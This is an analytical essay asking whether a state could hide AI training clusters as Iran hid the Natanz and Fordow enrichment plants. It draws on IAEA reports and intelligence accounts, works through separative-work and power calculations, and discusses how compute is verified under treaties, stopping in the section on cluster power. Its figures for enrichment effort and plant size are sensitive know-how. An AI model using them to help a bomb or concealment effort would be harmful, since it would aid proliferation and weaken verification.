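# Could AI training clusters be hidden as Iran's Fordow and Natanz enrichment halls were?

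## The two kinds of plant and three meanings of "hidden"

Iran built two uranium enrichment plants in secret. The larger, near the town of Natanz, is in halls dug from the surface and covered over. The smaller, Fordow, is inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Each became public before it had enriched uranium on an industrial scale. The chips that train the most capable AI models also fill large halls, so a state that wanted to train a model without its rivals' knowledge would face a similar question of whether it could bury the chips and keep them secret.

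An international agreement to limit AI development would need some assurance that no party keeps chips it has not reported. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking the declared uses of large-scale computing and checking that there are no undeclared ones. The second task includes showing that nobody has hidden AI data centres. A government that threatens to sabotage or bomb a rival's AI project also has to find the chips, without the rival's help. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out in *Verification of Frontier AI* that computing power is detectable, and so easier to monitor than data or algorithms, because it takes so much physical plant. This doesn't settle whether a cluster could be hidden, because a centrifuge hall is physical plant too, and Iran twice got a long way into building one before it had to declare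 it.

Writers on AI verification have already drawn on nuclear arms control for its methods and track record. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concluded that with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI treaties would be no worse than those nuclear treaties had managed. He also noted that an older safeguards system, designed around declared plants, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that the analogy is "methodological, not strategic" because some nuclear treaties rest on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, which they may not do in a race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly.

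### What each plant does

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The two behave alike chemically, so a plant has to sort them by weight. The uranium arrives as uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns to gas when warmed. Operators feed it into a gas centrifuge, a rotor that spins at very high speed inside a casing. The heavier molecules move towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235. To enrich it further, engineers pipe many centrifuges together into a cascade, in which each stage passes its richer gas forward and its poorer gas back. Enriched product comes off at one end and depleted waste, known as tails, at the other.

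Each cascade at Natanz had 164 centrifuges. According to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, Iran estimated that it fed 10,395 kg of uranium hexafluoride into the cascades between November 2008 and October 2009 and took out 924 kg of low-enriched product. Low-enriched uranium fuels power reactors, but Albright and Hinderstein pointed out in *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz* (2003) that the same plant could make highly enriched uranium for weapons if the government so decided.

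An AI training cluster is a set of AI chips joined by a network fast enough for them to train one model together. The chips sit in servers, which are mounted in racks. In training, the chips run batches of data through the model and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, after each batch. Each chip handles a share of the work, and the chips must exchange results before the next step can begin. This happens a great many times over weeks or months, so the network matters as much as the chips. Chips scattered across separate offices would not be a cluster, just as unconnected centrifuges are not an enrichment plant. Nearly all the electricity a cluster uses turns into heat, which cooling equipment carries away.

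A training cluster produces a file of parameters that can leave the building over a cable, whereas uranium sits in cylinders that somebody has to store, guard and move. Daley therefore says that a monitoring regime which catches a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model yields "information, not a warning". He also notes that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. This dual use is broader than the one Albright and Hinderstein saw at Natanz.

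### Natanz and Fordow

Iran first declared the Natanz site to the IAEA in February 2003, during a visit by the agency's director general. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) records that Iran described a pilot plant and a much larger commercial Fuel Enrichment Plant, which it planned to fill with over 50,000 centrifuges. "Natanz" here means the larger plant. At Fordow, inspectors verified in October 2009 that Iran was building a plant for 16 cascades, with about 3,000 centrifuges in total.

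| | Natanz | Fordow |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Halls built in the open, then covered | Tunnels in a mountain |
| Depth | About 8 metres | 80 to 90 metres (press figure) |
| Design number of centrifuges | Over 50,000 | About 3,000 |
| First declared to the IAEA | February 2003 | September 2009 |

The centrifuge numbers and the dates come from the IAEA's two reports. The rest of the table comes from less official sources. The Institute for Science and International Security (2006), a research group in Washington, published a series of satellite images of the construction at Natanz, going back to 2002, that show the enrichment buildings being covered with dirt, concrete and other materials. *Iran's Natanz Tunnel Complex* (Albright, Burkhard and Hannah, 2022) puts each of the Natanz enrichment halls only eight metres below ground, and Fordow much deeper.

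The exact depth of Fordow's halls is uncertain. *Inside Iran's Fordow nuclear site*, from Gulf News, gives 80 to 90 metres. *Iran's sensitive nuclear sites buried half a mile underground, Grossi says* (Iran International, 2025) reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the *Financial Times* that Iran's most sensitive nuclear sites are half a mile (about 800 metres) underground. The two figures cannot both be the depth of Fordow's halls. The lower one is safer to use, with the caveat that it comes from a news report.

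Accounts of Fordow have disagreed about whether Iran built it in tunnels. *Cut and Cover* (2009), posted on the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk soon after the site became public, found no tunnels in satellite images of the hill, only three halls that Iran had built in the open and had buried or was about to bury. The United States described an underground tunnel complex on a Revolutionary Guards base, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant* also describes a former Guards tunnel site, with two halls for eight cascades each. If the tunnel account is right, a knowledgeable observer who already knew where to look still got the method of construction wrong.

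### Secret, opaque, hardened

People who call a site "hidden" may mean that it is secret, opaque or hardened. A site is secret when outsiders don't know it exists. It is opaque when they know it exists but can't tell what is inside or what it is doing. It is hardened when an attacker would have trouble destroying it. A site can have any one of these properties without the other two, and the Iranian plants have gained and lost them at different times.

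Natanz permanently lost its secrecy in August 2002, when an Iranian opposition group revealed the site, and Fordow did in September 2009, when Iran disclosed it in a letter to the IAEA.

Outsiders' access to the two plants has varied over time. The IAEA's director general went inside Natanz in February 2003. Journalists touring with President Mohammad Khatami later stood two levels below ground in a vast empty hall meant for 50,000 centrifuges, Dawn reported. By November 2009 the agency had made 31 unannounced inspections of Natanz in under three years. Inspectors visited Fordow on 26 and 27 October 2009, about a month after Iran declared it. They examined every area, photographed the piping, took environmental samples and found no centrifuges yet in place. Both plants have been closed to inspectors since the strikes of June 2025. The New Arab reported in 2026 that Iran had not let inspectors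 return to its bombed facilities.

A third Iranian site, in an underground complex at Isfahan, shows the difference between secrecy and opacity. The IAEA knows of a reported new enrichment plant there, but its inspectors cannot tell whether the plant works or is just an "empty hall", according to NDTV's *Nuke Site Or Empty Hall?*.

As for hardening, Natanz had some from the start. Albright and Hinderstein cited press reports of walls more than two metres thick, noticed that the shape of the vehicle tunnel seemed to guard against a direct hit, and judged that only a large strike would destroy the underground buildings. Fordow has more, and hardening was Iran's official reason for building it. Iran told the IAEA that Natanz was under threat of attack and that it wanted a contingency plant so that enrichment would not stop. The agency still had questions about the plant's purpose. But the explanation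 at least made sense, since rock overhead protects machines from bombs whether or not the enemy has the address. (How well it protects them is another matter: the strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged both plants.)

Loose comparisons confuse these properties. "Iran put centrifuges under a mountain, so a rival could hide a cluster under one" confuses hardening with secrecy, and evidence that a site is hardened doesn't show that it is secret. The IAEA could follow the building work at Fordow in commercial satellite images despite the mountain. A second mistake is to assume that anyone who has found a building knows what it is for. This mistake is the easier one to make with data centres, because a data centre can be in plain view, with its owner's name on the gate, while outsiders have no way to tell what its chips are computing.

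### What to compare with what

To judge whether enrichment plants or AI clusters are easier to hide, it is fairer to compare them by the output their owners want than building by building. For enrichment, that output is the number of bombs' worth of uranium produced per year, and for a cluster, it is the training run it can complete in a given time. Buildings of the same kind can differ greatly in capacity. Natanz and Fordow are both underground enrichment plants, but the design for Natanz had about seventeen times as many centrifuges because Iran meant it to supply fuel for power reactors. Iran Watch noted that Fordow was too small for that. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Calculating the Capacity of Fordow*, thought its size suited neither a civil nor a military programme and suspected that it was one of several planned sites. Data centre buildings vary as widely, and one of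 them may hold a fraction of a cluster or the unrelated work of a hundred customers.

Enrichment has a standard measure of output, the separative work unit (SWU). It expresses how much sorting a plant has done, given how much uranium went in and how pure each stream came out:

SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)]

P, T and F are the kilograms of uranium in the product, tails and feed, and p, t and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. V is larger the further a stream's composition is from an even mixture, so the total grows as the plant separates the isotopes.

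The IAEA also has a standard figure for a bomb's worth of material, called a significant quantity. It is roughly the amount at which one can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of contained uranium-235. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, cautions against reading it as the minimum for a bomb. It is a planning figure that sets how often inspectors must visit. For plutonium, the US Department of Energy uses half the IAEA's figure.

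About 28 kg of weapons-grade uranium, enriched to about 90 per cent, contains 25 kg of uranium-235. Making it from natural uranium takes about 5,400 SWU and six tonnes of feed if the tails contain 0.3 per cent uranium-235. An operator with uranium to spare can leave 0.5 per cent in the tails, which reduces the work to about 4,300 SWU but raises the feed to nearly twelve tonnes.

Published estimates of Fordow's capacity range from a quarter of a bomb to two bombs a year, partly because they assume different output per centrifuge and partly because they allow different amounts of uranium per bomb. The Federation of American Scientists used IAEA data on Natanz to derive an output of 0.44 SWU per centrifuge per year. At that rate, 3,000 machines would perform 1,320 SWU a year and need about four years to produce one significant quantity. The Institute for Science and International Security, in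 *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article*, assumed 0.6 to 0.7 SWU, which it considered too low, and calculated that Fordow could produce 12 to 14 kg of weapons-grade uranium in a year, almost enough for one crude weapon. Iran Watch, in *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (2009), estimated two years per bomb at the rate Iran was then achieving, compared with an American estimate of one or two bombs a year. Estimates for Natanz vary even more, because Albright and Hinderstein assumed up to 5 SWU per machine in 2003, eleven times the Federation's later figure.

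The feed matters even more than the machines. Gulf News reported that Fordow was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. By the same formula, with tails at 20 per cent, producing one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium from that material takes only about 60 SWU, which Fordow would perform in under three weeks at its lowest estimated output. A plant's capacity in bombs per year therefore means little without a stated starting material. Natural uranium is the sensible baseline because it leaves out the work that other plants did earlier.

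The corresponding measure for clusters is the H100-equivalent, which expresses computing power as a number of Nvidia H100 chips, a type introduced in 2022. A newer chip may count as two or more. One H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training, and a large run might get 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, ten thousand H100-equivalents working for 90 days perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. This is in the range of what Baker and colleagues define as large-scale use, which is thousands of chips for several months. A cluster half the size can complete the same run in twice the time, just as half the centrifuges take twice as long to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. As with enrichment, the starting material matters, since further training of an existing model can take far less computing than training one from scratch.

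The IAEA's 25 kg figure for highly enriched uranium has been in use since at least 1980, when it appeared in the agency's first safeguards glossary. A training run of a fixed size is a less lasting measure of danger, because better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. Daley adds that reasoning models can gain new abilities from extra computing at the time of use, without a new training run. Any figure for the size of cluster worth finding therefore needs a date. Daley still thinks monitoring training compute is defensible in the near term, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination and can leave evidence before the model is finished.

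## How Natanz and Fordow were kept secret and exposed

Iran hid the two plants in different ways. At Natanz, it began building a large complex on open ground and lied about its purpose. At Fordow, it fitted out tunnels on a military base, where foreign intelligence services could watch the entrances but had trouble identifying what was being taken inside. Either method might also hide an AI cluster, so it matters how long each one worked and why it stopped working.

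### Natanz: a false purpose for a visible building

Much of what outsiders know about the concealment at Natanz comes from the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group that wanted to discredit the government. It revealed the site at a press conference in Washington on 14 August 2002. Jafarzadeh (2002), in *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects*, said that two construction companies had started the buildings two years earlier under cover of a desert-eradication project. Iran's Atomic Energy Organization had set up a front company in Tehran to handle the equipment. The organization had not told the governor's office in Kashan, which had authority over the area, about the project, which led to a dispute between them. A deputy governor of Isfahan province tried to visit the site but could not get in. That December, the group's *Information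 on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002) added that the money came from the Supreme National Security Council and bypassed the state's budget office.

These measures limited how many people in Iran knew the site's purpose, but they couldn't hide the excavation from above. Iran seems to have relied on nobody looking there, or on nobody understanding what they saw.

The opposition group had the right place but probably misunderstood what Iran was building there. Its December statement still described a site for producing nuclear fuel and supplying reactors. The Institute for Science and International Security correctly identified the site in public. Albright and Hinderstein explained that the institute used the group's "crude geographical information" to search the archive of DigitalGlobe, a commercial satellite firm, and found an image from 16 September 2002. On 12 December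 the institute announced that the site was unlikely to be a fuel fabrication plant. It thought the site might be an enrichment plant and, judging by the buildings, that gas centrifuges were the most likely method.

The image was taken in September, when the walls of the two main halls were exposed, so Albright and Hinderstein could measure each hall at about 190 by 170 metres. The image also showed the internal structure of a smaller service building beside them. By the next image, a few months later, a roof almost covered that building. A plant built in a pit and then buried is easiest to examine in images taken before it is covered, and those images remain available in archives to anyone who later learns where to look.

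The IAEA did not get inside Natanz until February 2003. Iran had told the agency in September 2002 that it was building fuel-cycle facilities, which prepare and process nuclear fuel, and the agency had arranged a visit for October (IAEA, 2003). Iran then asked to reschedule a December visit and gave no reason, according to the Arms Control Association. President Khatami acknowledged the enrichment plant in a television speech on 9 February 2003, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. Senior IAEA officials visited on 21 and 22 February. They saw about 160 centrifuges running without uranium in the pilot plant, and components for another thousand. The large halls were still under construction.

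Iran's silence up to then may not have breached its obligations, because its safeguards agreement at the time did not require it to admit inspectors to a new plant until six months before nuclear material arrived. In 2003 Iran accepted a stricter rule, the revised Code 3.1, under which a state must send preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build. An AI agreement would also need to specify when states must report a new cluster. If they had to report it only shortly before switching it on, a state could lawfully say nothing throughout construction.

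### Who knew about Natanz before August 2002

Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006) disputes the popular account that the opposition group discovered the site. It relies mainly on Mark Hibbs, a journalist at the trade publication *Nuclear Fuel*, who reported in December 2002 that American analysts had grown more suspicious of Natanz over about a year. They had high-resolution reconnaissance images and some information on Iran's procurement. Hibbs also reported that about six months earlier the IAEA had received the site's exact coordinates from the American findings. Jeffrey Lewis, who writes the blog, believes somebody then leaked the information to the opposition group, which garbled it. Lewis (2007) puts the group's press conference only a few weeks after the IAEA briefing.

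Others support at least part of this account. George Tenet, a former CIA director, said in 2004 that it was "flat wrong" to claim that Natanz had surprised American intelligence. The Washington Institute holds that intelligence agencies knew of some of Iran's secret sites long before the opposition group went public. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* reports a widespread belief that Israeli intelligence gave the group its evidence.

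This account has problems. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, confirmed the mid-2002 briefing to the Associated Press, according to Arms Control Wonk. But three months later, in *Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*, ElBaradei (2003) dated the information to "last September", which was after the press conference. He may have meant Iran's own announcement that month, or fuller information than a set of coordinates. Intelligence officials also have an interest in denying that exiles made the discovery first. And the group's statement contains details that no satellite could have supplied, such as the quarrel with the governor's office and the street address of the front company, so the group may well have had its own sources in Iran even if somebody else gave it the location.

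Hibbs's report is the best evidence for early knowledge. He published it just over four months after the press conference, and it describes a specific transfer of information that the recipient at first confirmed. According to Hibbs, American suspicions began around the end of 2001. If his report is rejected, the earliest documented detection is in August 2002. The difference is well under a year, so the dispute affects who deserves the credit more than how long Iran kept the secret.

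### Fordow: tunnels with another explanation

Iran put its second plant at a site that already had a reason to be guarded. International Reporting Project's *Iranian site prompts U.S. to rethink assessment* describes a military base in the mountains near Qom, full of tunnels and bunkers for storing rockets. Qom was known for its religious schools and had no known nuclear plants. Brannan, in *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran May Have Been Re-purposed*, judged that the plant began as an ordinary military tunnel facility, one of many in Iran. Observers who saw tunnel entrances there had no particular reason to suspect centrifuges.

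This history makes it hard to date the start of work. Iran told the IAEA that its Atomic Energy Organization received the site in the second half of 2007 and began building the enrichment plant then. The agency replied that commercial satellite images showed construction between 2002 and 2004, and continuously from 2006. Several member states alleged that design work on the plant began in 2006. Brannan, in *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date*, put the start of the plant's construction after January 2006 and before June 2007. He thought the tunnel entrances visible in 2004 and 2005 were probably for something else. The Institute for Science and International Security's *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* was less sure of this, because Iran later built much larger entrances in the same places, and it asked for documents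 to settle the matter.

According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*, Iranian officials argued that the tunnels weren't designed for enrichment, because they had to change the number of centrifuges in each cascade to fit the space. This is reasonable evidence that the tunnels predate the plan to enrich uranium there, but it doesn't show when Iran decided to install centrifuges, which is the date in dispute.

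Iran and the United States both had a legal motive for the dates they gave. In March 2007 Iran announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the stricter reporting rule. Iran's start date, later in 2007, fell after that announcement, while American officials insisted that construction began before it. The IAEA held that Iran could not drop the rule unilaterally, so it found that Iran had failed to meet its obligations even on Iran's own chronology. 2006 is the best starting date for measuring how long Iran concealed Fordow, because satellite evidence supports it and it leaves out years in which the tunnels may have held only rockets.

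### Watching a mountain without knowing what was in it

Western intelligence services were looking for a second Iranian enrichment plant before they found Fordow. An official in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009) said that once inspectors were at Natanz, Iran could not make weapons-grade uranium there without their noticing, and that if it expelled them everyone would assume the worst. A secret plant was therefore the obvious alternative. Any agreement that put inspectors into declared data centres would give analysts the same reason to look for undeclared ones.

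Accounts differ on when outsiders first noticed Fordow. TIME's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure* gives 2006, when Iran moved an anti-aircraft battery to the mountain. Officials told the International Reporting Project that they had studied the site since at least 2004. An Iranian opposition group says it drew attention to the tunnels at a December 2005 press conference and later gave details to UN officials. Iran answered that the site was closed military property, and no inspection followed.

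Analysts noticed the tunnels but were not sure what they were for. A US counterterrorism official told TIME that analysts "considered a number of alternatives". Roland Jacquard, a consultant in Paris, recalled that some suspected the site was a decoy to hold Western attention while Iran worked somewhere else. In 2007 the US intelligence community's assessment of Iran's programme concluded that any secret enrichment work had probably stopped in 2003 and not restarted. IPS's *NIE Reveals Qom Facility Followed 2007 Bush Threats* (2009) cites a source who knew the unpublished text and said that it contained no evidence of a second enrichment site, although American intelligence had the Qom tunnels under constant surveillance.

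The CIA and allied services became confident later, through other kinds of intelligence. They intercepted communications and, according to Jacquard, got into Iranian computers. The International Reporting Project reports that a series of breakthroughs in 2008 gave them details including the planned number of centrifuges. The U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility* says the accumulated evidence produced high confidence only "earlier this year" (2009). TIME reports that little doubt remained by that spring.

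The White House briefing is inconsistent on this point. One official said that the United States waited to disclose the site because a facility at an early stage of construction "could have multiple uses". When a journalist pressed him, he said that the government had information "from the very beginning" that Iran intended a covert centrifuge plant. If that information existed, it was evidently too weak to change the 2007 assessment. The officials were making a case against Iran and had reason to make their knowledge sound early and firm, so the later date is a safer estimate of when the United States confidently identified the site.

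In the terms used earlier, Fordow lost its secrecy towards foreign intelligence services between 2004 and 2006 but stayed opaque to them for at least another year, and possibly as many as five. Much of Iran's protection at Fordow therefore came from opacity. Opacity would also give a cluster some protection, possibly more than it gave Fordow, because a data centre's owner has many innocent explanations for the building. Richelson's *Underground Facilities* introduces declassified American records that describe how complex it is to collect and analyse intelligence on buried sites, so the services' slow progress on Fordow was probably not unusual.

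### The disclosure of September 2009

In a letter that reached the IAEA on Monday 21 September 2009, Iran said that it was building a new pilot enrichment plant, but gave almost no details. That Thursday, American, British and French intelligence officials briefed the agency in Vienna. The leaders of the three countries announced the site the next day at a summit in Pittsburgh.

The White House officials said Iran had written because it had learned its secret was out. But in the question-and-answer document prepared for the same disclosure, American officials wrote "We do not know" about Iran's motive. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad claimed that Iran had always planned to declare the plant. The timing favours the first explanation. By Iran's own reading of its obligations, it did not have to report the plant until about six months before bringing in nuclear material, and it did not expect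 to operate the plant until 2011, so it had little reason to write in 2009 if it thought its secret was safe.

The inspectors who visited in October found the pads where the centrifuges would stand, along with pipes, cables and electrical cabinets that had been installed but not connected. A utilities building already held transformers and water chillers. The plant also matched the extensive design information that member states had given the agency. Because no satellite could photograph the halls, this match is the best evidence that the foreign services' intelligence came from people, documents or communications close to the project.

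### How long each secret lasted

The table counts years from the start of digging at each site. It uses three starting dates for Fordow because the date is disputed. Sources often give only the year of an event, so the ranges allow for any point in that year. Figures are rounded to the nearest half-year.

| Years from start of work to: | Natanz (2000 or 2001) | Fordow, first tunnels (2002) | Fordow, renewed work (2006) | Fordow, Iran's date (second half of 2007) |
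|---|---|---|---|---|
| First notice by an intelligence service | 0 to 1.5 | 1 to 5 | Before the work, or up to 1 | Before the work |
| Identification as an enrichment plant | 0.5 to 2 | 5 to 7.5 | 1 to 3.5 | 0 to 2 |
| Public exposure | 0.5 to 2 | 6.5 to 7.5 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 1.5 to 2 |
| First enrichment | 5 to 6.5 | 8 to 10 | 4 to 6 | 3 to 4.5 |

For Natanz, the opposition group's statement implies a start in the summer of 2000, while Iran Watch says 2001. The first two rows use Hibbs's account, in which suspicion began at the end of 2001 and the American briefing took place in mid-2002. Without his account, both dates would move to August 2002. The IAEA dates the start of operations in the large plant to February 2007. For Fordow, the last row uses the 2011 start that Iran was planning in 2009, so those figures reflect a plan rather than an observed event.

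By the best estimate of Fordow's starting date, Iran hid the plant from the public for about three years. It hid Natanz for two at most. If Hibbs is right, foreign intelligence services knew about both plants before the public did. Both were publicly exposed before they could produce anything. Exposure came four and a half years before enrichment began in the large halls at Natanz, and one and a half to two and a half years before the planned start at Fordow.

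Enrichment plants take years to build and equip, which gave the intelligence services time to identify them, so these figures do not show how long a cluster could be hidden. At Fordow, the services needed between one and three and a half years after work resumed to be sure of the plant's purpose, and its planned start was still more than a year and a half away. If a developer could fit out a finished building faster than that, an equally slow identification would come too late. The 90-day training run described earlier might be over before analysts agreed on what the building was for. Building a cluster quickly may therefore matter as much as concealing it.

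When a secret site is publicly exposed also depends on diplomacy. American officials held back their knowledge of Fordow to build a stronger case. TIME reports that the Europeans wanted to expose the plant at once and the Americans were more cautious. The IAEA, which was responsible for verifying Iran's declarations, got its detailed briefing only after Iran had written to it. Baker notes that the agency relies on voluntary tips from national intelligence services to find undeclared sites. An AI inspectorate without its own means of detection would also rely on such tips, and a government that had found a hidden cluster might prefer to keep watching it rather than report it.

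### What gave the sites away

Evidence about Natanz came from the opposition group, which claimed sources inside Iran, and from American analysts, who had reconnaissance images and procurement records. Arms Control Wonk also cites a book by the journalist Ron Suskind, which says US intelligence had recruited a member of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network in the 1990s and left him in place to identify the network's customers. If that is right, the United States had an informant among Iran's possible suppliers before construction began at Natanz. Independent analysts later used satellite images to correct the public description of the site.

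Intelligence services used images to find the mountain site at Fordow and later to follow its construction, but the images did not establish its purpose. Iran presumably sent an anti-aircraft battery to protect the site, and the CIA inferred from its arrival that something there was worth protecting. Intercepts and infiltrated computers seem to have contributed most to confirming the services' suspicions. These methods depend on how many people and organisations have to share plans. A large AI cluster also has builders, suppliers and engineers, and somebody would have its layout and purpose on file.

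None of the accounts attributes the exposure of either plant to power draw or heat. The International Reporting Project reports that the services learned how much electricity Fordow was planned to use, but they obtained that figure by spying, along with the number of centrifuges. A retired official also mentioned data "beyond the visible light spectrum". That could include infrared images, which show heat. It could equally mean intercepted communications, since the article presents the data as evidence beyond satellite images and spy-plane photographs.

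Power and heat are absent from this story, but the services identified both plants before there was much consumption to measure. When Iran disclosed Fordow, the plant had no centrifuges to power and its electrical cabinets were unconnected. At Natanz in early 2003, only one small cascade was running, above ground. The two cases show that a hidden plant can be found without measuring power or heat, but not how much either would reveal once the machines were running.

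### The plants that nobody found

Natanz and Fordow are publicly known because Iran failed to keep them secret. Any secret plant that nobody found, in Iran or elsewhere, is missing from the comparison. The public evidence would be the same whether there were no such plants and concealment always failed, or there were two and it worked half the time. The times in the table are also biased because they cover only plants that were found. The average for all secret plants, including any still hidden, could be much longer.

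In 2009 the IAEA told Iran that the declaration of Fordow reduced confidence that no other nuclear plants were under construction. Iran denied having any. Foreign intelligence officials worried that they did not know where Fordow's uranium hexafluoride would have come from, since inspectors would almost certainly have noticed if Iran had taken it from the declared stockpile. One senior officer in the Middle East inferred from this gap in the supply chain that there was "almost certainly" another secret facility, but he did not name a site.

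The wider nuclear record is only somewhat reassuring. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest form of IAEA safeguards, which gives inspectors more access to undeclared locations. The older system did miss undeclared plants, but he found that the weapons programmes behind them were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon. However, he could only count violations that had been detected. Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections, and governments strengthened the system only afterwards. An assessment made just before they learned of Iraq's progress would have been far too favourable.

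The objection has limits. A secret plant has to stay hidden for as long as its owner needs it, and the longer it runs, the more people know about it and the more material has to move in and out. Fordow is also evidence that intelligence services can find smaller plants. Albright and Hinderstein had warned in 2003 that Iran could build a small centrifuge plant that would be extremely difficult to detect, yet the services found Fordow, which was far smaller than Natanz. But they were looking for such a plant in one closely watched country, so the case is a poor guide to how often a worldwide search would succeed.

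Concealment partly worked at the new enrichment plant reported at Isfahan, more than twenty years after Natanz was exposed and in one of the most closely watched nuclear programmes in the world. The IAEA learned of the plant when Iran declared it in June 2025, shortly before the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, in *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, believe that Iran had been building it in secret inside the tunnel complex there. They quote a November 2025 report in which the IAEA said that it did not know the plant's precise location or whether it contained nuclear material.

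## Electric power

Electricity use played no known part in exposing Natanz and Fordow, and centrifuges use so little that even a running plant might not have stood out. A plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year uses roughly 200 kilowatts, about as much as an office building. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips needs about 180 megawatts, more than 800 times as much. These figures are uncertain, and the gap is much smaller under some assumptions.

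### What a centrifuge plant draws

A plant's power is the number of machines, times the watts each one draws, times an allowance for pumps, cooling and lighting. The rotor spins in a vacuum, so once it is up to speed the motor only has to overcome a little friction and drag. Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, put this at 200 watts per machine for the P-2, a Pakistani centrifuge that performs 5 SWU a year. Habib took the wattage from a report by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (2004). Iran's first model, the IR-1, descends from the older and slower P-1, so 200 watts is probably too high for it. At that figure the design capacities of the two plants give:

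- Fordow: 3,000 machines × 200 W = 600 kW
- Natanz: 50,000 machines × 200 W = 10 MW

These totals cover only the machines. If the rest of the plant used the same amount of power, the totals would double to 1.2 MW and 20 MW.

Floor area can be used to check the 10 MW figure. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) gives a typical centrifuge plant's power use as about 160 watts per square metre, similar to a food-service business. The two main halls at Natanz measure about 190 by 170 metres each, or 64,600 square metres together, which implies 10.3 MW. The inputs are too rough to expect such a close match, but the result suggests that doubling the 10 MW figure is too generous.

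A second calculation does not support the first estimate. Habib also cites a 1978 figure of about 100 kWh of electricity per SWU for centrifuges. The Federation of American Scientists' estimate of 0.44 SWU per machine gives Fordow 1,320 SWU a year, which would take 132,000 kWh. That averages only 15 kW for the whole plant, or 5 watts per machine, which is one fortieth of the first estimate.

The 1978 figure presumably describes machines that separate well. A motor uses about the same power whether its rotor separates well or badly, so a poor centrifuge needs far more electricity per SWU. But 200 watts also looks wrong for the IR-1, because it implies about 4,000 kWh per SWU. Gaseous diffusion, the older method of pumping uranium gas through membranes, needed about 2,500, and centrifuges replaced it in large part because it used so much electricity. The true total for Fordow's machines probably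 lies between 15 and 600 kW. The upper end is safer to use here because it makes the gap with a cluster look smaller.

The best-known estimate for a plant that makes one bomb's worth of enriched uranium a year is from Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). In a passage quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), Kemp wrote that one diesel generator could run such a plant and a school cafeteria could hold it. By Habib's figures, about 1,000 P-2 machines drawing 200 kW would make 25 kg of 90 per cent enriched uranium in a year. That is slightly less than a significant quantity, which counts only the uranium-235. A full significant quantity needs about 1,080 machines and 216 kW, well within the range of an ordinary standby generator. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Habib thanked Alexander Glaser for his help, and Glaser has written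 on centrifuges with Kemp.

Enrichment did once need power on the scale of an AI cluster. In a 2025 lecture at MIT, Kemp described K-25, the American diffusion plant from the Second World War. It covered 44 acres, employed 12,000 people, used three times as much electricity as Detroit and could make about 20 weapons a year. Roughly 2,500 modern centrifuges in a building the size of a school gymnasium can now do the same work. (Each would have to perform about 43 SWU a year, so these are much better machines than Iran's.)

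### What a cluster draws

Published power figures for 100,000 H100s differ mainly because they include different equipment. Each chip draws up to 700 watts. It sits in a server with ordinary processors, network cards, fans and power supplies, and the switches connecting the servers also use electricity. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) starts from 70 MW for the chips alone and reaches about 150 MW after adding the rest of the servers and the network.

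The other common figure, about 130 MW, covers only the servers. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at a maximum of 10.2 kW, or 1,275 watts per chip, which comes to 127.5 MW for 100,000 chips. The difference of 20 MW or so between the two figures goes to switches, storage and other equipment outside the servers.

Cooling adds to the electricity the computers use. Teague and colleagues note that ventilation and cooling have historically taken 25 to 40 per cent of the electricity in air-cooled data centres, but only 3 per cent in Microsoft's experimental underwater one. An extra fifth is a reasonable allowance for a modern site on land.

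| Equipment counted | Watts per H100 | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 700 | 70 MW |
| Complete servers, at maximum rating | 1,275 | About 130 MW |
| Servers, network and other computing equipment | 1,500 | 150 MW |
| The same, plus a fifth for cooling | 1,800 | 180 MW |

These figures are close to the maximum, and a working cluster may average less. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a lower, rounder figure of 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 1,000 watts each. At that rate, the larger cluster would need 100 MW.

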